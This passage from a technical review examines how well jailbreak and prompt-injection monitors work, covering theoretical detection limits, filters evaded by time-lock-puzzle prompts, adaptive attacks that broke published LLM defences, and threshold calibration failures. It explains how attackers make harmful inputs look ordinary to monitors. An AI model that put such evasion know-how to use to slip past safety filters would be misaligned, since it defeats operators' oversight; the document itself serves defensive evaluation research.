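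The monitor flagged 306 of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks (12.1%) and 523 of the 3,474 other conversations (15.1%). Pratap and colleagues call the others clean, but those conversations appear to be failed attacks, so 15.1% is not the false-positive rate for ordinary users. Some of the poor detection may also come from how the team built the monitor. The original publication reported a 93% success rate on its own benchmark but did not specify how to accumulate the scores, so the team supplied the running total themselves. Half of their runs scored turns by keywords, which could easily miss a harmful goal phrased politely, and the headline figures combine those runs with runs that used a language model.

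### How well any threshold can do

The overlap between harmful and harmless cases limits every threshold. Let P be the distribution of a signal over harmful cases and Q its distribution over harmless ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of values:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The values that raise an alarm are one such set. Its probability under P is the true-positive rate and its probability under Q is the false-positive rate, so

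true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

Suppose a signal is low, medium or high with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for harmless cases, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for harmful ones. The total variation distance is 0.3, which is the largest gap any rule using this signal can achieve between its true-positive and false-positive rates. Flagging only the high values reaches this limit, with a true-positive rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Swapping the two sets of probabilities leaves the distance at 0.3, so a signal that tends to be higher for harmless cases is as useful as one that tends to be higher for harmful ones.

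*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, gives an equivalent form, Le Cam's lemma. A detector's miss rate and false-positive rate always add up to at least 1 − TV.

Suppose that the scores for harmless and harmful text each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. The threshold is then 2.33 above the average score for harmless text.

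| Gap between the two averages | Total variation distance | AUROC | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |

With a gap of 3, the AUROC is nearly perfect, but the monitor still misses a quarter of the attacks. The total variation limit allows a true-positive rate of up to 88%. A threshold halfway between the averages reaches the limit, but it flags 6.7% of harmless cases. With no gap, the monitor flags attacks as often as harmless cases.

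*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies the same reasoning to AUROC, which cannot exceed

1/2 + TV − TV²/2

and proves that some pairs of distributions reach this value. Read backwards, the formula shows what a good test result implies. An AUROC of 0.9 means that the distance between the tested attacks and the tested harmless cases is at least 0.55. The distance for other attacks could be anything.

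A small distance is less of a problem if the monitor can combine several messages from the same source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that any distance above zero allows reliable detection given enough independent samples. In the bell-curve example, averaging nine messages cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a gap of 1 works like a gap of 3 and detection rises from 9% to 75%. Somebody who sends hundreds of similar attempts from one account is therefore easier to detect than somebody who needs only one message.

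The limit also treats harmless traffic as a single known distribution. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) criticizes this assumption in AI-essay detectors, since students differ in how they write. Chatbot users differ too, and if one group's ordinary messages average one unit above the harmless mean, the threshold in the table flags 9% of them. Test results also depend on which harmless prompts are used. The entropy signal in *What Intermediate Layers Know* separates harmful requests well from everyday ones, but its values for harmful requests overlap substantially with those for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as a story about identity theft.

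### When attacks are rare

As the earlier example showed, most alarms can be false when one request in 1,000 is an attack. When one in 10,000 is an attack, only 0.7% of alarms are correct, even for the monitor with a gap of 3. Out of a million requests, it catches 75 of the 100 attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Raising the threshold from 2.33 to about 4.26 would make half of the alarms correct, but the monitor would then catch only one attack in ten.

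The result depends heavily on the assumed share of attacks, which operators seldom know. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring, assumes 8%, based on the rate of malicious user queries. At that rate, 87% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the share of correct alarms over a range of plausible rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks may be more common.

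Detectors meant to notice when an attacker has taken over an AI agent can also have a high AUROC but raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studied one with an AUROC of 0.936. If 2% of runs were attacks, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Another, with an AUROC of 0.879, would raise 12 false alarms for every true one at that rate. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, one in 250 of its alarms would be correct.

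The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary runs, 22% of failed attacks and 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. A false-positive rate therefore means little unless we know which harmless runs it was measured on. The gap between 12% and 22% suggests that the 15.1% false-positive rate in *Breaking the Assumptions*, which was measured on failed attacks, may overstate how often that monitor would flag ordinary runs.

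### Ordinary and harmful at once

When an attacker chooses inputs deliberately, a monitor's detection rate on a fixed collection of attacks matters less than whether any input can do the harm while keeping the signal in its normal range. If no such input exists, the monitor works against everyone. But an attacker who can find such inputs can use them exclusively, and the true-positive rate then falls to the false-positive rate or lower. This can happen even if the signal widely separates past attacks from harmless traffic.

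Harmful inputs with ordinary perplexity clearly exist. All of the roughly 69 successful jailbreaks in the audit looked ordinary at the thresholds tested, and people can put almost any request into ordinary words. Such inputs may be rarer for a signal more closely connected to the harm, because changing an input to make that signal look normal may also weaken the attack.

Monitors that read content catch many fluent jailbreaks, so fluency alone is evidently not enough to evade them. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a guard model that caught 96% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, a public collection outside its training data. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) finds that current filters can often block existing jailbreaks, especially those not designed to evade a filter. Both results come from attacks already in circulation,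 so they don't settle whether an attacker could find new ones that evade these monitors.

A guard's performance can also vary widely between attacks. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a guard model called Llama Guard let through 3% of GCG prompts and 21% of those from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves more readable prompts. Another guard, GradSafe, let through 77% of GCG prompts and 4% of AutoDAN prompts. Either guard's results on one attack would have poorly predicted its results on the other. All three guards in the study let through at least 98.5% of sessions from ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack. ActorAttack succeeded only 16.3% of the time without a guard, but Llama Guard, the best of the three on average, reduced that success rate only to 16.2%.

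### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

Researchers asked this question about images before jailbreaks existed. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Classifiers that resist such changes are hard to build, so many researchers tried to detect the altered images and reject them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting these images is not much easier than building a resistant classifier if computation is unlimited.

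Suppose that a detector labels an original image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε of it. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that never rejects and that resists alterations of up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

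The search always finds an image, because the original lies within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts the original. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image, and so at most ε from the original. Within that distance, every label the detector gives is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that resists alterations of ε/2 can be turned into a detector that works at ε.

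The proof works for any true measure of distance, so it also covers a prompt in which an attacker changes a limited number of tokens. A detector that handled any 20 changed tokens would yield a classifier that handled any ten. But that classifier would have to search through the possible replacements, and with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to replace just ten given tokens, which is too many to try.

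Tramèr uses the proof to check whether published claims are plausible. The classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and researchers know of no way to make classifiers much more robust just by using more computation. So if a detector's claimed results imply a record-breaking classifier, the claim is suspect. Of 14 published detectors, 12 failed this check. The results claimed for one 2019 detector implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30%. The main reason for the failures was that most developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

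This result does not carry over directly to jailbreaks. The proof concerns small alterations of natural inputs, while someone writing a jailbreak can submit any text, and a role-play is not a slightly altered version of some original prompt. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, give this difference as one reason the proof does not apply to their more general setting. Another is that they limit the computation available to each side. For prompts, the result is a reason for scepticism but not a proof. A simple statistic that caught every jailbreak would have solved much of the problem of recognising harmful requests, and it is hard to believe that perplexity does this.

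### Filters with less time than the model

Theorems about computation are more directly relevant to monitors that use little compute. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, a language model and a source of harmful prompts can exist such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

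The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. A well-known one asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known method is to square r again and again, t times in a row, and extra processors don't help. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut that takes far fewer steps. The construction locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle, and to anyone who has not solved it the result looks like random bits. The construction then writes a prompt with an ordinary language model, using these bits as the random numbers that pick each token. The target model recovers the bits from the prompt, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, and follows the instruction.

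When a harmful prompt is hidden in a puzzle that no fast filter can solve, any statistic that can be computed quickly, including perplexity, behaves as it would for harmless text. Otherwise, that statistic could serve as a fast filter. The total variation distance between the harmful and harmless prompts can still be large, because a filter with unlimited time could solve the puzzle. This distance limits how well any detector can perform, but a fast detector may perform far below that limit.

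The target model is artificial, because it contains a special mode for solving puzzles. An earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), concedes that the model's behaviour may be "contrived", but replies that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. It cites the theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts in 2016. It also argues that an outside filter ought to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a fair argument against anyone who guarantees a filter without looking inside the model, but it doesn't estimate how often a particular filter fails on a model that nobody built to defeat it.

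But the imbalance that the proof assumes does exist in practice. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that a filter is typically limited to a few model calls or a lightweight classifier, while the main model can reason at length about the same input. Ball and colleagues also report small experiments in which existing filters missed more harmful prompts when the prompts took more work to understand.

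If the model and the attacker share a secret key, Ball and colleagues' result no longer requires the filter to be faster than the model. Even a filter with far more computing power than the model fails, provided it cannot break the cryptography. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) uses a similar assumption to argue that nobody can efficiently predict which inputs trigger a model's hidden behaviour, even from the model's activations. The extension to activations looks doubtful, because the model must use the secret key in its weights to detect the trigger before acting on it. A probe may therefore be able to read from the activations whether the trigger is present.

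### What the proofs leave open

Other impossibility results have conditions that matter just as much. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) builds on the halting problem, which no program can solve because none can decide for every program whether it stops. It cites earlier work by Glukhov and colleagues, who used a related theorem to show that no filter can decide exactly which outputs are permissible when the outputs describe programs. An operator can avoid the problem by blocking every program the filter cannot verify. This makes the filter too strict rather than unsafe, although the paper also considers cases in which the blocked material is needed for safety.

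*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a wrapper around a model cannot remove every failure if it both preserves usefulness and is continuous, meaning that small changes to a prompt lead to small changes in what the wrapper passes on. A filter that blocks everything above a threshold changes its output abruptly at that threshold, so it need not be continuous.

Filtering the output can be much easier than filtering the input. Ball and colleagues prove that an output filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, but only where the harm is hard to recognise. Where the harm is easy to recognise, they note, an output filter is trivial to build. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that searches each reply for a fixed list of secrets. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed.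 The list specifies exactly what to block, however the attacker phrases the prompt. But an exact search can miss a disguised secret, and Glukhov and colleagues showed that such censorship fails if the recipient can reverse the disguise.

Gluch and colleagues study attackers and defenders with unequal amounts of computation. They prove that any classification task a program of limited size can learn has either a single attack that fools every defender with less than about the square root of the attacker's resources, or a single defence that withstands every attacker outmatched to the same degree. If the stronger side had a million units of computation, the weaker side would have fewer than about a thousand. The theorem does not determine which of the two exists for recognising harmful prompts.

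Gluch and colleagues also construct a task, under cryptographic assumptions, on which a defence that computes more after seeing the input beats every fixed model with the same training budget. This supports using extra computation on each input, which low-compute decoding signals are designed to avoid. The practical evidence is mixed. Gluch and colleagues cite experiments by Zaremba and colleagues in which longer reasoning made models more robust to many attacks, except where the attacker could cut the reasoning short or divert it. They also cite a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues, in which defences that do extra work on each input took more computation to run than fixed ones but were no better against adaptive attacks.

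## How should a monitor be tested against an attacker who adapts?

For most monitors, nobody can prove whether harmful inputs with ordinary-looking signals exist, so testers have to search for them. Many developers instead run the monitor on a fixed set of attacks, but even a perfect score on that set is little evidence that no such inputs exist.

Suppose a monitor catches all 1,000 attacks in a test set. Its true miss rate for attacks of that kind could still be 0.3%, because at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain no misses about one time in twenty. Someone who submitted 1,000 fresh attacks of the same kind would then have a 95% chance of getting at least one through, without adapting to the monitor. An attacker who studies the monitor will use attacks of a different kind, and the perfect score puts no limit on the miss rate for those.

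### Three rounds with image classifiers

Researchers who tried to protect image classifiers ran into this problem repeatedly between 2017 and 2020. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors that seven recent papers had proposed for adversarial images. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows how the developer trained it, and one who knows everything about it. Six detectors did much worse than believed even against the first attacker, who used a stronger standard program. One had caught 99% of the adversarial images made by two simple programs, but it caught 81% of those made by the stronger program and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. The attacker with full knowledge got past all ten.

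Some of the detectors had picked up a real statistical difference that adversarial inputs don't need to have. One detector worked well on a popular set of handwritten digits because the border pixels in those images are almost always exactly zero, and the attack programs changed them. On small colour photographs, the difference vanished. The gibberish that perplexity filters caught in 2023 was a similar by-product of the program used to search for attacks.

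The detector that held up best measured the model's uncertainty, much as an entropy monitor does. It runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and adds up the variance of the outputs. It caught 95% of adversarial photographs when the attacker didn't know about it, and still caught 60% under Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. A numerical problem had kept that attack's search from balancing the uncertainty score against the goal of fooling the classifier. With a better objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Evading the detector required altering the photographs about five times as much, but people still couldn't see the changes.

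A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found the same kind of failure in seven of nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. An attack program usually alters an image step by step, following the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. The seven defences made the gradient useless, for example by rounding pixel values or adding randomness. This stalled the program, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. New attacks beat six of the seven completely and the other partly.

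Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attacker's search has stalled, such as random guesses finding what the search missed, larger alterations not raising the success rate, and attackers doing better with less access. The developers of one defence had reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access but only 67% against one without it. That should have been a warning, since full access can't make an attacker weaker. A better attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 30%.

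By 2020, nearly all developers of new defences were testing them against adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they picked, using well-known tools. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

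One of the thirteen is the direct ancestor of today's logit monitors. It adds random noise to an image and checks how far the gaps between logits move:

shift(i) = average of [z(i) − z(y)] with noise − [z(i) − z(y)] without noise

Here z(y) is the logit of the predicted class and z(i) is that of another class. The detector flags the image if the shift exceeds a threshold for any i. Its developers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Standard attacks produce images with large shifts because they make the classifier either abnormally confident or so undecided that a little noise changes its answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for images whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Detection fell to 17%, and then to zero once they included the noise in the search, so the detector flagged the attack images less often than real photographs.

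The developers had mistaken the behavior of two attack programs for a property of all adversarial images. However, Tramèr and colleagues note that logits are much harder to match on classifiers trained against adversarial images. This matters for monitors of language models because the same signal might be more reliable on a more robust model.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly contradicts this. It presents a program that assembles attacks from reusable parts of earlier ones. In tests on 24 defences, the program found between 3% and 51% more adversarial images than the best standard tool on ten of them, and did about as well or better on the rest. Such a program makes a good minimum test, but it can only combine ideas from existing attacks. The underlying problem of defending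 against adversarial images remains unsolved. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the defences that survive adaptive tests either scale poorly to large models or guarantee protection only against very small changes.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, repeated the exercise for language models with twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They thought testing had become worse than it was for images a decade earlier, because most developers reused fixed lists of old attacks or ran general-purpose attack programs unchanged.

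All their attacks follow one loop, which is to propose a prompt, score the defended system's response, keep the most promising candidates and try again. They ran it in four ways:

- A gradient-based program, GCG, which they used on only one defence because they consider such programs unreliable for text.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a model that writes attacks gets five tries per session, sees the results, and is trained on its scores.
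- An evolutionary search, in which one model rewrites earlier candidates and another grades the outcome from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per case.
- A public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, they chose the attacks they expected to work best. The table gives the success rate of the best automated attack. For defences that can protect different models, it gives the result with Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MELON, where the result is with Llama 3.3 70B.

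| Family | How the defences work | Success of the adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Mark trusted text, repeat the user's request, or add an optimised safety prompt | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | Train the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filters | Run a separate classifier on the traffic | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
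| Secret knowledge | Run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel 100%, MELON 95% |

These figures aren't a ranking of the defences, because the benchmarks and definitions of success differ. For Data Sentinel, for example, success meant getting past the detector and making the model do a different task from the one it was given.

PIGuard is the main exception, but with it switched on, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still resist attacks if the operator tuned it to an acceptable false-positive rate. Keeping a defense's workings secret can reduce attack success. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the hidden check and 95% with full knowledge of it.

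The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly why fixed attacks are a poor test. The benchmark's standard attack had a 0% success rate against this model, both without a defence and with each of the seven defences the team added, so a developer who relied on it could not have told whether any defence helped. The evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 75% with PromptGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 47% with Spotlighting. Some defences may therefore have helped on this model, though results vary a lot between runs, and Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini.

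As a group, people did better than programs. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%. The comparison gives people an advantage, because hundreds of them might try a scenario that the program attempted once. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

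None of the eleven defences with a public design reads perplexity or entropy. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product, so outsiders can't check what it reads. The study's reinforcement-learning attack did use perplexity, scoring its candidates partly by how improbable the desired reply was under the target model. The result therefore applies to decoding signals only by analogy. The analogy is hardly needed for perplexity filters, because researchers have attacked them directly. For entropy, logit margins and reasoning length, the result is a good reason to distrust detection rates from fixed attacks, but it doesn't show how far those rates would fall under adaptive attack.

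The analogy is also weaker where an operator can hide the monitor's output. In the automated attacks on filters, the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which few operators would show to users. But the contestants didn't know which defences were running, or whether any were, and they still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters.

### How much computing power should the attacker have?

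Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large amount of computation and test whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that real attackers have limited resources, using the older security idea of a work factor, the effort an adversary needs to break in. Engineers ask whether a break-in is feasible for a realistic adversary as well as whether it is possible. On this view, a monitor that makes attacks difficult enough could do as much good as one that makes them fail.

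Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence may rely on computational difficulty only if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as in cryptography. They don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of commodity graphics processors can beat it in 24 hours. Athalye and colleagues similarly argued in 2018 that a defence that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second.

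For these twelve defences, the disagreement makes little difference. Where the evolutionary search succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Almost anyone could afford that many queries. PIGuard raised the median on Gemini from 13 to 46, a real but small increase.

The objection has more force when a defence multiplies the computation an attack needs by thousands, but the computation counted has to be that of the least demanding attack that works. *Risk Under Pressure* measured how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half of all requests. GCG needed 20 trillion operations against a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 400 trillion against one with seven billion, a twentyfold increase. An attack that only fills in ready-made templates needed 8 trillion and 23 trillion,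 less than a threefold increase. Testing only GCG would greatly overstate how much safer the larger model is. Even 400 trillion operations would take an A100 less than two seconds at its peak speed.

An attacker can run out of queries as well as computation. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, argue for counting queries to the target model, because every attack needs them and because repeated suspicious queries can lead a provider to restrict or suspend an account. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise gives competing attacks the same number of queries, citing the price of access and the risk of detection. The number of queries allowed can change which attack looks stronger. In He and colleagues' tests on a Llama model, one attack had a higher success rate than another after five queries per request (60.5% versus 43.5%), but a lower one after 100 (91.5% versus 96.0%).

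When testing a monitor, it makes sense to give the attacker two budgets. The test should allow plenty of work on the attacker's own copy of an open model, because the operator can't see it. Queries to the live system need a separate budget, because any of them can raise an alarm.

### False alarms on real traffic

A realistic test needs a suitable threshold as well as a strong attacker, because the detection rate depends on both. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can go wrong with the threshold even when attackers don't adapt. It tests four detectors that read a model's internal activations or gradients, along with a windowed perplexity filter, on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attacks came from twelve published families and had not been changed to evade the detectors.

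To limit a detector's false-positive rate to 5%, testers score a set of harmless prompts and set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. Tehabsim and colleagues first did this with 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts that real people typed to chatbots. On ToxicChat, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% limit. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance can push the false-positive rate above 5%, but rarely above about 9%, and most combinations were higher than that.

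When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using real prompts, false alarms returned to about the intended rate, and detection fell. These are the results for the perplexity filter, with detection averaged over the twelve families:

| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, curated 5% threshold | Detection, curated 5% threshold | Detection, real-traffic 5% threshold | Detection, real-traffic 1% threshold |
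| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3 | 12.2% | 28.6% | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| Mistral | 13.8% | 35.7% | 21.3% | 12.3% |
| Vicuna | 17.4% | 22.6% | 12.1% | 8.5% |

Most of the little detection that remains at 1% comes from very few attack families. On the first three models, the filter caught every prompt from a suffix attack called SAA. That family alone adds 8.3 percentage points to the average, between half and two thirds of the total.

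In most cases, the internal detectors caught more attacks than the perplexity filter with the curated threshold, but their detection rates fell further with the realistic one. On Llama 2, MTK's rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. At a budget of 1%, it caught 12.5%. No internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average at that budget on any model, although some had average AUROCs above 0.95.

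SAA also shows how misleading AUROC can be. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.92 for this family but caught only 0.2% of its prompts at the 5% budget, because nearly all the attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. On Llama 2, detection of the same family jumped from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so a slightly different sample of calibration prompts could have changed the result from failure to success. The perplexity filter was much worse on average, but it caught the prompts that MTK missed. This is a reason to run it alongside other detectors, at least until attackers make their suffixes more probable.

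MTK also depends on a bank of example prompts. Changing a quarter of its harmful examples to resemble SAA raised detection of SAA on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Fixing a monitor for an attack it missed can therefore make it worse at catching others, and a developer who retests only on that attack won't notice.

The models are small and mostly old, and two public collections can't represent every operator's users. But the weakness the study found is in the calibration method, so newer models won't fix it. The study's attackers didn't adapt, so its detection rates are probably higher than they would be against a determined attacker.

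### A test protocol

The following test for a monitor based on a decoding signal combines these lessons. It uses the example of a windowed perplexity filter that protects an agent with access to a user's email.

1. State the monitor's assumption in a form that one counterexample could refute. "Attacks tend to have high perplexity" is too vague. A better version is "no message that makes the agent send private data to a stranger has a perplexity below T in every ten-token window". As in the audit by Pratap and colleagues, the developer should write it down before looking at any results.

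2. Fix the false-positive budget on real traffic, and set T from that before the attack begins. Carlini and Wagner recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate back in 2017. A 1% threshold from 200 messages depends on the two most extreme ones, whereas with 10,000 messages it depends on 100. A separate and more recent sample should then confirm the rate, because users change.

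3. Name the attacker's access and budget. The description should cover what the attacker knows about the filter, whether they see its score or only a refusal, how many live queries they get, and how much computation they can use elsewhere. Athalye and colleagues would at least let the attacker query the system and know its architecture and training method. One attacker in the test should know everything, including T, and some should be people, since people still find attacks that programs miss. If the monitor's score will also enter a training reward, the training process needs a test of its own.

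4. Require that the harmful behaviour survives. An attempt counts only if the same message both stays below the threshold and makes the agent send the data:

   success(B) = share of harmful goals for which the attacker finds, within B live queries, a message x with harm(x) = 1 and m(x) < T

Here m(x) is the highest perplexity in any window of the message. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) gives its attacker a joint goal of this kind, to get unsafe output and evade the detector at the same time. Separate rates for the two, like those Jain and colleagues reported for short strings, don't measure how often the same attack achieves both.

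5. Report cost as well as success. A curve of success(B) from one query to the full budget is more useful than its last point. The report should also include the computation used, the number of alarms that the attacker set off along the way, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes. The same attack with the filter switched off gives the baseline, without which nobody can tell what the filter contributed.

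The fourth step needs human checking, because automatic judges of harm make mistakes that a search will exploit. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to earn high scores by repeating a string many times, so those scores did not measure how well the defence worked. Tehabsim and colleagues reviewed 40 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful and found that only three contained harm that somebody could act on. Errors like these make a monitor look weaker than it is. Judges can also miss real harm, which makes the monitor look stronger than it is.

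If the attack fails, the next thing to check is the search. Athalye and colleagues' warning signs suggest some quick checks for text. With the threshold removed, the search should do as well as it does against an unprotected agent. Its success should rise steadily as the threshold loosens, and neither random rewording nor an attacker with less access should beat it. A search that fails any of these checks has probably stalled, so its low success rate is weak evidence about the filter.

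A search that passes all of these checks shows only that this team did not get through the filter with this budget. If the developer then changes the filter, even just its threshold, someone who knows about the change needs to attack it again.

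## Do entropy and logit patterns expose a jailbreak, and can they be manipulated?

Entropy and logit patterns often differ between harmful and harmless prompts, but they expose jailbreaks less reliably than the headline figures suggest. Four monitors from 2026 rely on these patterns, but much of the evidence for them comes from plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, and none of the teams tested its monitor against an attacker who knew about it. It is therefore still mostly unknown whether an attacker could make the patterns look normal, though a few results are relevant.

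### Entropy trends inside the network

The monitor in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, published in June 2026, reads the prompt before the model has written anything. It works in three steps:

1. At each token of the prompt, take the model's internal state at a layer partway through the network. Convert it into logits with the matrix that the model normally applies only after its last layer. This shortcut, the "logit lens", gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped computing there.
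2. Turn the logits into probabilities and compute their entropy, which gives one value per token.
3. Measure how steadily these values rise or fall from the start of the prompt to the end.

The third step has several versions. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions:

τ = (pairs in which the later value is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / all pairs

If the entropies at four tokens are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, the later value is higher in one pair and lower in five, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. A simpler measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down, the example scores 0.67, because two of its three steps go down.

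The study tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. It paired each of three public collections of harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) with each of two sets of harmless prompts, from UltraChat and WildJailbreak. The table gives the average AUROC over these six pairings. The middle layer is about two thirds of the way through each network.

| Model | Monotonicity, middle layer | Kendall's τ, middle layer | Average entropy, middle layer | Average entropy, last layer |
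| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The study concludes that average entropy carries little signal and that the trend matters instead. This is fair for the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, but at the last layer, average entropy does nearly as well on Llama and Qwen as the best trend measure does in the middle layers. The two columns for average entropy come from an appendix that seems to score each measure in whichever direction works better, which inflates the scores of weak measures but makes little difference to strong ones. The last layer is also more convenient for an operator to monitor, because its entropy comes from the model's ordinary logits, while measuring the trend in the middle layers requires access to the network's internal states.

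The entropy trend that indicates a harmful prompt also depends on the model. Entropy tends to fall across harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen, and to rise on Gemma. Assuming the wrong direction would turn Gemma's AUROC of 0.80 for Kendall's τ into 0.20, much worse than guessing. The method involves no training, but an operator still needs labelled harmful and harmless prompts to find the direction for each model, and may have to find it again after fine-tuning.

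Some of the signal may have little to do with harm. On Llama, the highest entropy in the prompt reaches an AUROC of 0.93 at the first layer, where the network has barely begun to process the text. Longer prompts have more entropy values, so their maximum tends to be higher, and a difference in prompt length between the collections could produce this result. The study leaves a comparison with simple measures such as length and topic to future work.

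A third set of harmless prompts adds to the suspicion. JailbreakBench, a public test set for jailbreaks, includes harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. When these prompts replaced everyday ones, the average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. The lowest AUROC was 0.09, with StrongREJECT on Llama, which means the harmless prompt scored as more harmful than the harmful one in 91% of pairs.

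If the two groups were similar, the AUROC would be near 0.5. It is far below that, so the monitor must be responding to some other difference between the collections, perhaps in format or wording. *What Intermediate Layers Know* acknowledges that the score reflects how a prompt is constructed, not whether it is harmful, and presents the method as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector.

### The compliance–refusal margin during an answer

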